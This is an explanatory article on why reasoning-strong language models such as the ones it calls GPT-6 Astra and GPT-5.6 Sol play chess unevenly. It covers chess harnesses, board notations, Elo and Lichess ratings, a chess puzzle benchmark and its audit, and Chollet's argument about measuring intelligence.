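# Why language models that excel at reasoning benchmarks can still play chess badly

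## How a language model plays chess and how its play is scored

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text by training on a very large amount of writing. Its developers usually train it further to answer requests. The strongest recent ones are reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. The amount of working a model is allowed to do is called reasoning effort. These models now score near the maximum on many hard tests of mathematics and abstract puzzle-solving, but their chess results are much less even. In mid-November 2026, the public table *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which is anchored to ratings on the chess server Lichess, placed the best language model near expert strength and several others from the same year close to a program that picks legal moves at random.

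Language models that excel at reasoning benchmarks can still play chess badly, which is puzzling because chess has fixed rules, no hidden information and a huge written literature for a model to learn from. Whether skill on reasoning tests transfers to chess depends on what a model has to do to play. To judge how badly a model plays, readers also need to know who measured its play, against whom, and on what scale.

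Researchers used chess to measure machine intelligence before the field had a name. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) traces the practice to the 1950s, when Claude Shannon and Alan Turing wrote about how a computer might play, and to the following decades of matches between programs and ever stronger humans. Chess suits this purpose because both players see the whole board, the rules settle the result, and there are human players to compare a machine with at every level from beginner to world champion. Some researchers call chess the "drosophila" of artificial intelligence, after the fruit fly that geneticists use for experiments.

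IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Later programs such as AlphaZero combined a neural network that evaluates positions with a powerful search. Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025), in *LLM CHESS*, note that some of the methods behind chess engines have worked elsewhere, but that the engines themselves are specialised for chess and do not generalise. A general language model, by contrast, was not designed for chess, which is one of thousands of subjects in its training text.

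### From text to a move

A language model produces only text, so it needs another program, called a harness, to play chess. The harness describes the position to the model in words or symbols, looks for a move in the reply, checks the move against the rules and updates the official board.

In the harness that Kolasani and colleagues built, every turn opens a new conversation, with no record of the earlier moves. The opening instructions list three commands, which let the model get a drawing of the board, get a list of the legal moves, or play a move. If the model plays a legal move, the opponent replies. If the move is illegal, the harness returns an error message with the current position. The model loses the game if it makes three failed attempts at one step of the conversation or takes ten steps without playing a move. The harness for the Lichess-anchored ladder instead gives the model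 the position in two forms, along with the whole history of the game and the model's own earlier reasoning. It allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game.

A language model produces a chess move the same way it produces any other text. The network assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. No part of this procedure checks moves against the rules, so nothing in it prevents an illegal move. The model can keep its moves legal only through patterns it learned in training or reasoning it writes out before answering. Some tests forbid this written reasoning and reject any reply that contains more than a move, while others allow many pages of it.

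### One position in three notations

Harnesses describe positions in three common ways. Here is the same position in each of them, after White has moved a pawn and a knight and Black has moved one pawn:

```
Move list (standard notation)
1. e4 c5 2. Nf3

Move list (UCI notation)
e2e4 c7c5 g1f3

FEN code
rnbqkbnr/pp1ppppp/8/2p5/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKB1R b KQkq - 1 2

Drawn board
r n b q k b n r
p p . p p p p p
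. . . . . . . .
. . p . . . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K B . R
```

The columns of a chessboard are labeled a to h, and the rows are numbered 1 to 8, starting from White's side. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's, with N for the knight because K stands for the king.

A move list records how the game reached the current position, but the reader has to work out where the pieces are. Suppose the model considers moving Black's bishop from f8 to d6. The move is illegal because a black pawn on e7 blocks the way, yet e7 appears nowhere in the list. The model has to start from the initial arrangement, apply each move in order, and conclude that the pawn has not moved. This is easy after three half-moves (a half-move is one move by one side). By move 40 there are about eighty, and one early mistake can make every later position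 wrong. In the "Blindfold" mode of *ChessArena*, a competition among language models, the model gets only the move history, and the organisers call it the hardest of their four modes.

Standard notation adds a small difficulty because "Nf3" names only the piece and the square where it lands, so the reader must know the position to tell which knight moved. UCI notation, which engines use, gives both the starting and landing squares, as in g1f3, so Wen and colleagues chose it for their test. They also point out that all these notations are so common online that models' training data almost certainly includes them.

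The FEN code gives the current position, so a model doesn't have to replay the game. It lists the rows from the eighth down to the first, with a digit for each run of empty squares, so "5N2" means five empty squares, a white knight and two more empty squares. After the rows come the side to move (b for Black), the castling moves still open to each side, a field for a special pawn capture (en passant), the number of half-moves since the last capture or pawn move, and the move number. The model still has to work out how the squares line up. To establish that Black's queen on d8 can go to a5, for example, it has to find that c7 is the "1" in the second row listed, b6 is inside the "8" of the third, and a5 is the first of the two empty squares that open the fourth.

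A person sees that diagonal at a glance on the drawn board. A model receives the drawing as one long string, in which a square directly below another comes sixteen characters later, though every square has its own symbol and the spacing is regular. The drawing also does not show whose turn it is or whether the kings may still castle, which is why Kolasani and colleagues switched to FEN when they ran a version of their test without the list of legal moves. Even FEN does not record earlier positions, so it cannot show whether a position has occurred three times, which would allow a player to claim a draw.

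### What an engine does instead

A chess engine such as Stockfish stores the board exactly, commonly as a set of 64-bit numbers in which each bit stands for one square, so it doesn't have to read the position from text. It generates every legal move from the stored board. Black has 22 in the position above: fifteen with pawns, four with knights and three with the queen. The engine makes one of these moves, generates White's replies, makes one of those, and continues to some depth. It then scores the position at the end of each line and works backwards, assuming each side picks its best move.

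The number of lines grows fast. If each side had about 30 moves at every turn, four half-moves would produce 810,000 sequences, and good engines owe much of their strength to rules for discarding lines early. However deep the search goes, the engine keeps track of where every piece stands, so it never considers a line in which the bishop jumps over the pawn on e7.

A reasoning model can do something similar in its written working by naming a move, a reply and a further move. It then has to track the board correctly through text alone in every line it considers. Researchers have directly studied how far the network also represents the board in its internal activity.

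### The abilities that a game requires

A whole game therefore requires several abilities, and a failure in any one of them can lose it. The model has to know the rules. It also has to know where the pieces are, which requires state tracking, the computer science term for keeping an exact account of a situation that changes step by step. It needs some judgement of which positions are good, and it needs to look ahead, since a move that seems good may allow a reply that ruins it. Finally, it has to give its answer in the form the harness accepts.

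Wen and colleagues test most of these separately, with 3,500 questions that follow the order in which people usually learn the game. A question about the rules might ask for all the legal moves of one piece. To test state tracking, they give the model a FEN code and up to fifteen half-moves and ask for the FEN code of the resulting position. Other questions ask it to spot standard patterns, such as a fork, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Puzzles from real games test lookahead. Each has a single best move and a solution shorter than six half-moves, and only the first move is scored. To test judgement, they ask the model to pick the engine's evaluation of a position from a short list of numbers. The last group of questions asks which written comment fits a position, which tests talking about chess more than playing it.

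The answer format matters in whole games. In the test by Kolasani and colleagues, a model that keeps sending malformed commands loses, just as it does if it is checkmated. They count the two kinds of loss separately, since a win rate alone doesn't distinguish them.

The legal-move rate is the share of a model's attempted moves that the rules allow. A high rate can be misleading because a game requires many legal moves in a row. If errors were independent, a model with a rate of 99.5 per cent would get through 40 moves without an illegal attempt about 82 per cent of the time, while a model with a rate of 95 per cent would do so about 13 per cent of the time. If the harness allowed one retry at every move, the second model would forfeit only about one game in ten, so the same model's results can differ greatly between harnesses.

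### Ratings and what they compare

The usual summary of playing strength is an Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts the score between the players, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

In mid-November 2026, GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort had a rating of 1996 on the ladder. This OpenAI model has near-perfect reasoning scores but plays chess at club level. Maia-1900, a neural network that imitates human players of a certain level, was rated 1816. The exponent in the formula is therefore (1816 − 1996)/400 = −0.45. Ten to the power −0.45 is about 0.355, so GPT-6 Astra's expected score is 1/1.355, or about 0.74 points per game. Over a hundred games that is 74 points, for example 74 wins and 26 losses,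 or 60 wins, 28 draws and 12 losses. The International Chess Federation's official table (FIDE, 2023) gives the same 0.74 for any gap from 180 to 188 points.

That prediction is only as reliable as the ratings used to calculate it. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1895 to 2096 for GPT-6 Astra after 61 games. Its expected score against Maia-1900 would be 0.61 at the lower end and 0.83 at the upper end. Many models on the ladder have played fewer than twenty games and have even wider intervals.

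A player's rating changes when results differ from the prediction. Under the FIDE rules, an established adult player below 2400 gains or loses 20 times the difference between the actual and expected scores, so the stronger player in the example would gain about 5 points for a win and lose about 15 for a defeat. Kolasani and colleagues estimate a model's rating in a single calculation. They hold the engine opponents' ratings fixed and find the rating at which the model's expected scores add up to the points it actually made. They then add 35 points because their models always play Black, the slightly weaker side. Neither method can determine the rating of a player who wins or loses every game, because any sufficiently large rating gap fits that result.

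Only differences carry information in all this. One could add 1,000 points to every rating in a group and no prediction would change; FIDE itself calls its scale arbitrary. A rating therefore means something only within its rating pool, the set of players among whom its owner earned it. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns readers against direct comparison between sites, and the number 1500 shows why:

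- On Lichess, new players start at 1500 and the median stays close to it, so 1500 describes a player in the middle of the pool. The site uses Glicko-2, a successor to Elo's system that also tracks how uncertain each rating is.
- On Chess.com, which uses the older Glicko-1 and lets newcomers choose their own starting figure, 1500 lies far above the middle. Kolasani and colleagues give an average of 611 over some 63 million players.
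- A FIDE rating comes only from slow games in registered tournaments, with at least an hour for each player, and FIDE publishes nothing below 1400. Its 1500 belongs near the bottom of a list of people who play competitively.

Ratings from different chess sites can be roughly converted. *Converting Chess.com to Lichess Ratings*, published on the Lichess site, compares more than 75,000 games by matching players from the two sites whose moves agreed equally well with an engine's choices. By its formula, a Lichess rapid rating of 1500 equals about 1190 on Chess.com, and the gap closes towards 2500. The formula assumes that equally precise players are equally strong, which is plausible for people but less certain for language models, because they may make different kinds of errors. The conversion to FIDE ratings relies on a survey of players, in which a FIDE rating of 1500 corresponds to roughly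 1770 on Lichess.

A program that picks its moves at random can get very different ratings on different scales, even though its strength is the same. On the Lichess-anchored ladder it has a rating of 400, which the maintainer assigned because Lichess ratings go no lower. Kolasani and colleagues had the same kind of program play thousands of games against an engine with estimated Chess.com ratings, and arrived at a rating of −122.

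### Centipawn loss and blunders

A rating requires many games, but researchers can use a chess engine to score a single move. Engines evaluate positions in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, so +100 means that White's advantage is worth about one extra pawn. The centipawn loss of a move is the difference between the engine's evaluation after its own best move and its evaluation after the move played. If Black played the pawn move g7g5 in the position above, White's knight could take that pawn and Black would get nothing in return, so the loss would be on the order of a hundred centipawns.

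The trouble with averages of this number is that the same loss matters more in some positions than in others. Lichess gives the example of 300 centipawns, about the value of a knight. In a level game that is a disaster, and in a game already won or lost it hardly matters. The site therefore converts centipawns into an estimated chance of winning, fitted to real games:

Win% = 50 + 50 × (2/(1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)) − 1)

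Losing 300 centipawns from an even position lowers a player's chance of winning from 50 per cent to about 25 per cent, but losing the same amount from +1200 lowers it only from 98.8 to 96.5 per cent.

A blunder is a move that throws away a large part of the winning chances, but sources set different thresholds. Kolasani and colleagues set theirs at 30 percentage points, with 20 for a "mistake" and 10 for an "inaccuracy". Chess.com's help page, *How are moves classified*, starts blunders at 0.20 expected points, which is 20 on the same scale, though the site also uses the player's rating to estimate the chances. Losing the knight in a level game, a drop of 25 points, is thus a mistake by the first standard and would be a blunder by the second. Kolasani and colleagues cite Lichess for their thresholds, but Lichess calls this same loss a major blunder in its own explanation.

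## GPT-6 Astra: near-perfect reasoning scores and club-level chess

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports scores of 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games with unexplained rules. By mid-November the model, at high reasoning effort, had played 61 games on the Lichess-anchored ladder, winning 22, drawing 11 and losing 28. Its rating of 1996 corresponds to roughly 1760 on the FIDE scale, the level of an ordinary club player.

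### The two reasoning tests

Expert mathematicians wrote and checked the FrontierMath problems for the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest several days. Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest problems. Epoch has published two and keeps 41 private, so OpenAI's exact figure of 97.6 per cent corresponds to 40 problems out of 41.

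The model works on one problem at a time. It can reason and run Python code within a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). It then submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number or a formula. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, however good the working.

Astra got a near-perfect score on problems with known answers, but it solved only 3 per cent of the open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, or about two of 68. Adamczewski and Bloom took the conjectures from the list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, gave Astra a budget of $300 for each, and required a computer-checked proof or disproof.

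ARC-AGI-3 requires no mathematics and almost no knowledge. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, in which the player has at most five keys, an undo button and the option of selecting a cell. The games come with no instructions, so the player has to learn what the keys do and how to win by trying things, and then complete a series of levels that combine more and more of the game's mechanics. The designers avoided letters, numbers and any resemblance to existing games. They tried each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two finished every level.

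The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful person takes h actions to finish a level and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, and a model cannot get full marks for a game it leaves unfinished. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, it tried four leading models, which scored from 0.10 to 0.50 per cent.

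Half a year later Astra had saturated the test, scoring too close to the maximum for the test to measure further progress. The score depended heavily on the harness, though. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7 per cent in the foundation's standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The 99.9 per cent score comes from a second harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. Astra scored 96.7 per cent in that harness even with reasoning effort set to "none". At maximum effort it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

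This may matter for chess too. The ladder's harness passes a model's earlier reasoning back to it when available. If the harness receives only the visible part of Astra's reasoning, Astra plays chess in conditions closer to the standard condition. Any handicap should be smaller than in ARC-AGI-3, because a chess position contains nearly everything a player needs to choose the next move, while a player of an unexplained game has to remember what it has learned about the rules.

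### How the ladder arrives at 1996

At each turn, the ladder's harness sends the model the position as a FEN code and a drawn board, along with the game so far and the model's earlier reasoning. The model, which plays without a chess clock, must reply with a single move in UCI notation and gets one retry if the move is illegal.

The rating scale is based on four programs with fixed ratings: the random mover, Maia-1900, the weaker Maia-1100 (rated 1628), and Eubos, a conventional engine rated 2357 that gets 15 minutes a game plus ten seconds a move. The ladder calculates every other rating from games against these four and games between the models. It has no minimum rating, so the weakest models are rated −500.

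| Player | Reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eubos | – | 2357 | fixed | 64 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | medium | 2243 | 2038–2449 | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | medium | 2037 | 1923–2152 | 60 |
| GPT-6 Astra | high | 1996 | 1895–2096 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | high | 1867 | 1637–2098 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | medium | 1864 | 1661–2066 | 14 |
| Maia-1900 | – | 1816 | fixed | 262 |
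| GPT-5.4 | high | 1148 | 956–1339 | 30 |
| Random mover | – | 400 | fixed | 2,003 |

Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from November 2026, is probably stronger than Astra. The gap of 247 points is about twice the combined uncertainty of the two ratings, but thirteen games is a very small sample. Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's model from the same month, is rated 129 points below Astra, but eleven games are not enough to establish that it is weaker. A model's release date is a poor guide to its ranking. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from 2023, is rated 1643, while GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is rated close to the random mover.

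Another weakness of the ratings near the top is that no anchor lies between Maia-1900 at 1816 and Eubos at 2357, the range that contains the best language models. Eubos had won 63 of its 64 games and drawn the other. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1996 should score about 0.11 points a game against it, and a player rated 2243 about 0.34. The standings do not show which models Eubos faced, so its record does not contradict those ratings. But because Eubos almost never drops a point, its games provide little information about how close the best models come to it, and the best models' ratings depend mainly on games against the Maia networks and one another. The maintainer also expects language models to do worse against people than these ratings suggest, because people are better at finding and exploiting systematic weaknesses.

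Illegal moves explain only part of Astra's losses. Of its first attempts at a move, 99.5 per cent were legal. If its games averaged 40 moves, it made about twelve illegal attempts across all 61 games. Even if each had led to a forfeit, sixteen losses would remain, most likely because Astra played worse moves than its opponent.

### What more reasoning buys

The ladder lists many models several times, at different levels of reasoning effort. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview shows the largest effect with a reasonable number of games at each level:

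| Reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Games | Legal-move rate | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| minimal | 328 | 176–480 | 20 | 92.4% | $0.02 |
| low | 649 | 517–781 | 36 | 94.6% | $0.13 |
| medium | 1866 | 1662–2069 | 27 | 97.9% | $1.27 |
| high | 1755 | 1505–2004 | 18 | 98.3% | $2.46 |

From low to medium effort, the cost rises tenfold and the rating rises by about 1,200 points. Both rows use the same network, so the extra knowledge or skill must have been available to it at low effort too. Some of the gain comes from playing fewer illegal moves. At low effort, the model attempts about two illegal moves in a 40-move game, and each leaves it one error away from forfeiting.

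The cost doubles again from medium to high effort, but the rating does not rise. Astra gained 132 points between medium and high effort, but the intervals for its two ratings overlap. Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, is rated 1758 at low effort, 2025 at medium and 2124 at high, though the low-effort rating is based on five games and the high-effort rating on six. More reasoning thus raised one model from very weak play to club level, but the gains above that level are smaller and much less certain.

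### Comparing the tasks feature by feature

Mathematics problems, puzzle games and chess games all have definite rules and results that a program can check. They differ in most other respects:

| Feature | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-3 | A game on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Those of ordinary mathematics | Fixed, but the player has to discover them | Fixed and public |
| What a program checks | One final answer | Completion of each level, and the number of actions | The legality of each move, and the result |
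| Opponent | None | None beyond scripted obstacles such as guards | A player that can exploit mistakes |
| Decisions that depend on earlier ones | Steps of working, then one submission | From a handful to about fifty actions in a level | Often 40 or more moves |
| Recovery from an error | Free until the model submits | An undo button, at the price of an action | One retry after an illegal move, none after a bad one |
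| Code | Python | None in the standard harness | None |
| Likely presence in training | Private problems, some of them open to OpenAI | Private games, unlike the public ones by design | Huge numbers of games, books and comments |

Based on training data alone, chess should be Astra's best result. Its FrontierMath score needs some care because OpenAI paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* states that OpenAI had access to 28 of the 48 private problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions, while Epoch held back the rest. Access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 per cent of those it could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. That was an earlier model, but Astra missed only one problem in total, so it solved all, or all but one, of those Epoch had held back.

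Two more promising explanations are that chess moves can't be taken back and that the player faces an opponent. A mathematician who notices a wrong step can go back and correct it, losing only time, and so can a model with a million tokens to use. A chess player who makes 39 good moves and then gives away the queen will usually lose. The chance of having made a serious mistake grows with each move, as it does with illegal moves. A model that avoids serious mistakes on 98 per cent of its moves has only about a 45 per cent chance of playing 40 moves without one. A competent opponent lowers that chance further by steering towards positions where mistakes are likely.

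Astra's ARC-AGI-3 run also cost far more per game than its chess. ARC Prize spent $18,817 on the run that scored 99.9 per cent, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The chess ladder recorded an average cost of $1.58 a game for Astra, though the true figure is higher because some usage data are missing. An ARC-AGI-3 game can take hundreds of actions, so the gap per decision is smaller, but Astra probably did far less work in a game of chess.

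Astra's play in ARC-AGI-3 also counts against the simple explanation that its chess suffers because it cannot keep track of a changing board. ARC Prize found that the model recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact notation of its own. One note gave the turn number and the player's location, direction and carried items. In a separate experiment where it could run code, Astra wrote programs to read the board, model the game and search for a solution, including a maze solver that it extended to handle combat and moving patrols. Astra could presumably write a small chess engine too, but it has no opportunity to do so on the ladder, where it has to do any searching in words.

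Finally, the three scores use different standards of comparison. The baseline for ARC-AGI-3 is the median person who completed a level, from a group that the foundation did not select for skill at puzzles. Astra, with a chess rating of 1996, would be expected to score 0.95 points a game against the median Lichess player, who is rated about 1500, so it would easily pass a chess test with the same kind of baseline. FrontierMath has specialist-level problems, and Astra's chess rating looks low only in comparison with that result.

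### What transfer would predict

Transfer means that skill on one task improves performance on another. A weak form of transfer would mean that a model plays better chess when it reasons more. The ladder supports this at lower effort levels, and Kolasani and colleagues found a clear separation between reasoning and non-reasoning models in their chess test, much as on other tests of complex reasoning.

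A stronger form of the claim is that the models with the best reasoning scores will also be the best at chess, but the evidence for this is poor. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40 per cent on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games in March 2026, while Astra scored 62.7 per cent even in the standard harness. Yet after about 60 chess games each, Gemini is rated 2037 and Astra 1996, too close to tell which model is stronger.

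OpenAI's own models fit the prediction better. GPT-5.4 scored 0.20 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and 1148 on the ladder, and Astra, released six months later, scored far higher on both. Progress was not steady, because GPT-5.5, released between them, played far worse than either. Ratings also cannot show whether the overall rise came from transfer or from more chess in Astra's training.

*ARC-AGI-3* offers an account that would explain both patterns. On this view, reasoning models do well in a field if they have enough knowledge of it and were trained with exact feedback on whether their answers were right. Their apparent general reasoning is then closer to practice in particular kinds of reasoning. Chess easily meets both conditions, since the literature is vast and an engine can grade any move. A model's chess strength would therefore depend on how much its developer had trained it on chess, and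 its mathematics scores would be a poor guide to it. But the paper also held that reasoning models had a limited ability to cope with new fields. Astra succeeded within months at games that the foundation had designed to be new, which makes that part of the account harder to defend.

### Chollet's argument and the reply to it

François Chollet, who designed the ARC tests and co-founded ARC Prize, gave a general reason not to read much into a chess result. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given its starting knowledge and the experience it needed, and treats skill at any one task as only a product of that process.

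A person's skill at chess is good evidence of general ability. Nobody is born knowing the game, so a strong player must have used general abilities to learn it, and could have used them to learn something else. A machine can become skilled in other ways, because its makers can build in the knowledge, as IBM did with Deep Blue, or supply more training data. Chollet describes this as being able to "buy" skill.

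To show how far data alone can go, Chollet imagines a program that only stores situations with a good action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored with the most similar one. Given unlimited examples from a video game, the program could reach any level of skill at that game, but it would be useless at any other and would teach its makers nothing about general intelligence. Chollet concludes that a fair test has to control for built-in knowledge, experience, and how different the test is from anything the system has practised.

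The argument concerns success, and Astra's chess is closer to a failure. A common reply is that a general reasoner should be able to play a game competently if it knows the rules. The blog post *Personal evaluation of LLMs, through chess* uses chess as its test because better reasoning should be more obvious there than almost anywhere else. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* sets a much lower bar, arguing that models that pass mathematics tests and doctoral-level exams should easily beat an opponent that moves at random.

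Chollet's own essay gives this reply some support. He accepts that a system with general abilities such as planning and evaluation could use them to solve chess, and denies only that good chess shows a system has them. If he is right, bad chess is stronger evidence about general reasoning than good chess is. Good play may come from stored examples, but a model that knows the rules, has time to think and still plays no better than random must lack something that a general reasoner would have.

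How much this counts against Astra depends on what one expects of a reasoner who has not practised. Knowing the rules and being good at mathematics does not make a person a club player, and most people need long practice to reach 1760 on the FIDE scale. Astra plays well compared with a clever beginner, but its training text almost certainly included more chess than any person could read in a lifetime. A person who had absorbed all of that and could solve research problems in mathematics would surely play better than Astra. The random-mover version of the reply avoids this difficulty, because beating random moves takes very little practice. Astra meets that standard, but several other recent models with good reasoning scores do not.

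ARC-AGI-3 may also fail to measure the general ability that Chollet has in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that tests of this family may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle. Astra's mixed results are consistent with that objection, but also with Astra being a capable general learner that never had much reason to become good at chess. ARC Prize makes only a limited claim for its test, whose games are deterministic and have closed-ended goals, and does not describe Astra as a general intelligence.

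Under Chollet's definition, deciding between these readings requires measuring how quickly Astra improves at chess with a given amount of practice. That depends on how much chess it had already seen, but a ladder rating shows only the level it reached.

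## GPT-5.6 Sol: strong on chess puzzles, weaker in whole games

GPT-5.6 Sol does very well on chess puzzles but only moderately in whole games, so the difference between chess and mathematics cannot explain its results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated 9 July, presents Sol as the company's new flagship. Two days later, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) ranked Sol first of 55 models on a set of chess puzzles, with 64 per cent correct, and second of 38 on FrontierMath Tier 4, with 34 of the 41 private problems solved. On the Lichess-anchored ladder, Sol is rated between 1495 and 1587 at its three higher levels of reasoning effort, close to the median Lichess player.

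### Making and scoring the puzzles

The puzzles come from Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of 100 positions that appear in no other source. A program generates them by playing out whole games. Each side's first six moves are random, and the engine Stockfish then plays the rest at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions in which one move is clearly best and the weakened version chose a different one. The program discards a position if the best move captures an undefended piece or takes a more valuable piece with a less valuable one, because most players would see such a move at once. The program keeps about one position for every five games.

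A typical puzzle is harder than a typical move in a game, because in every puzzle a player of some strength made a mistake, and the filter has removed the simplest chances. The random openings also lead to positions unlike those in human games.

The model receives a FEN code and a request to find the best next move. It gets no picture and no record of the earlier moves. In the current version, it can write up to a million tokens before it submits a move in UCI notation, such as b1c3. Only an exact match with the answer key earns credit, so a second-best move gets none even if it also wins. With about 30 legal moves, choosing at random would score roughly 3 per cent.

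When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, the best frontier model scored under 40 per cent. Seven months later, Sol scored 64 per cent. With 100 questions on the test, the 95 per cent confidence interval for Sol's score is about 54 to 73 per cent, so the progress is real even though the exact score is uncertain.

### Five people on the same test

Epoch AI also gave puzzles to five chess players. Each worked alone on 20 puzzles drawn at random, without an engine or AI, and recorded the time taken. Four had US Chess Federation ratings, which come from tournament games, and player E had a Chess.com rating.

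| Player | Rating | Correct | Mean time per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2400 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 2.0 minutes |
| B | 2035 | 15 of 20 (75%) | not reported |
| C | 2265 | 10 of 20 (50%) | 3.2 minutes |
| D | 1700 | 9 of 19 (47%) | 6.5 minutes |
| E | 2000 (online) | 8 of 20 (40%) | 6.8 minutes |

Player D has only 19 puzzles because someone accidentally revealed an engine's solution to the other one.

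The players' puzzles were harder than the full set of 100. AI models scored an average of 5.4 percentage points lower on them. If Sol's score dropped by the same amount, it would get about 59 per cent. The five fairly strong players together got 57 of 99, or 58 per cent, so Sol would perform about as well as their average on these puzzles.

The puzzle scores do not follow the ratings closely. Player B matched player A despite a rating 365 points lower, and both did much better than player C, whose rating lies between theirs. Twenty puzzles are too few to tell whether this is luck, since the 95 per cent interval for a score of 15 out of 20 runs from about 53 to 89 per cent. Either way, the baseline can't be used to convert a puzzle percentage into a rating.

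### Runs that ended without an answer

Generality Labs, an independent organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed the puzzles in October 2026 and rated them "Verified". Earlier that month, Stewart (2026) had announced Benchmark Reviews in *The Epoch Brief*, describing it as Epoch's initiative to provide consistent information about AI benchmark quality.

The auditors' most important criticism was that the benchmark counted unfinished runs as failures. Several configurations of Anthropic's Claude often used up their token budgets before giving a move, and the scores did not distinguish these runs from ones where the model chose the wrong move. The auditors recommended reporting unfinished runs separately, along with those that a provider's content filter had stopped.

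Epoch AI changed the harness in version 2, released on 14 October. Most current models are limited to about 128,000 tokens in a single response, and the new harness prompts them to continue when they reach that limit. If a model uses up the whole budget for a puzzle, the harness requests an immediate move at the lowest reasoning effort and records the answer as forced. It also shows models how many tokens they have left. These changes made token-limit failures less frequent. Content filters stopped only 25 of the first 14,800 attempts in version 2.

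The auditors had two smaller complaints. First, version 1 used a language model to extract the chosen move from each reply, though this judge made a negligible number of mistakes. Version 2 has the model submit its move through a tool and automatically compares it with the key. Second, they found that token budgets and judges had varied within a single recorded version, and that nobody had publicly documented the differences. Epoch AI has since published the code and a change log, but its records were too poor to establish which version of Stockfish had chosen the answers.

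Epoch AI re-ran every model it could and found the version 2 scores "broadly similar" to the old ones. The two sets of scores are not exactly comparable, so it stopped displaying the version 1 results, including Sol's 64 per cent. Sol may have ranked first in July partly because rivals ran out of tokens. An unfinished run can only lower a model's score, so this would not have inflated Sol's.

### The same model in whole games

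On the ladder, Sol has played between 17 and 23 games at each of four levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Rating | 95% interval | Wins, draws, losses | Legal-move rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 1225 | 1035–1414 | 10, 3, 10 | 98.9% |
| medium | 1507 | 1311–1704 | 11, 3, 7 | 98.9% |
| high | 1587 | 1416–1758 | 12, 4, 7 | 98.7% |
| extra high | 1495 | 1293–1697 | 8, 3, 6 | 99.0% |

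The intervals for the three higher levels overlap almost entirely, so these games don't establish which level is best. Even the highest interval ends at 1758, below the 1816 rating of Maia-1900, the network that imitates human players. A rating of 1587 implies that Sol would score about 0.21 points a game against Maia-1900 on average.

Player D in the human baseline solved 47 per cent of the puzzles, and Sol would be expected to solve about 59 per cent, yet D would very probably beat Sol over a series of games. D's 1700 rating comes from US federation tournaments. The federation uses its own scale, so the comparison is inexact, but tournament ratings run lower than Lichess ratings for players of the same strength.

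Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview may show the opposite pattern. It came out in November 2025, a month before Epoch AI reported that no frontier model had reached 40 per cent on the puzzles. At high effort, its ladder rating is 1963 after 51 games, and its interval of 1813 to 2112 is entirely above Sol's. If Epoch's statement covered Gemini at a similar setting, Gemini is worse than Sol at the puzzles but much better at whole games. The setting matters greatly, because Gemini's rating is only 623 at medium effort.

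### What a puzzle leaves out

Someone solving a puzzle usually knows that there is something to find. The people in the baseline knew that each position had a single best move, so they could keep looking until one stood out. The models' prompt asks only for the best next move, but a model could guess from the form of the question that there is a single best one. In a game, players have to recognize such positions themselves. Most positions allow several reasonable moves, and a player who treats an exception as routine may lose the game. A reasoning model may reason less about a position that looks quiet, but the ladder's results do not include the evidence needed to check this.

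Epoch AI filters out puzzles whose answer is a simple capture, so the test contains few of the chances that decide games between ordinary players. It doesn't measure how often Sol would overlook a free piece or leave one of its own undefended.

Having to work out the position from a list of moves makes models play badly in some tests, but it cannot explain the weaker games here, because the ladder also supplies a FEN code and adds a drawn board. If anything, the model has more help in the games than in the puzzles.

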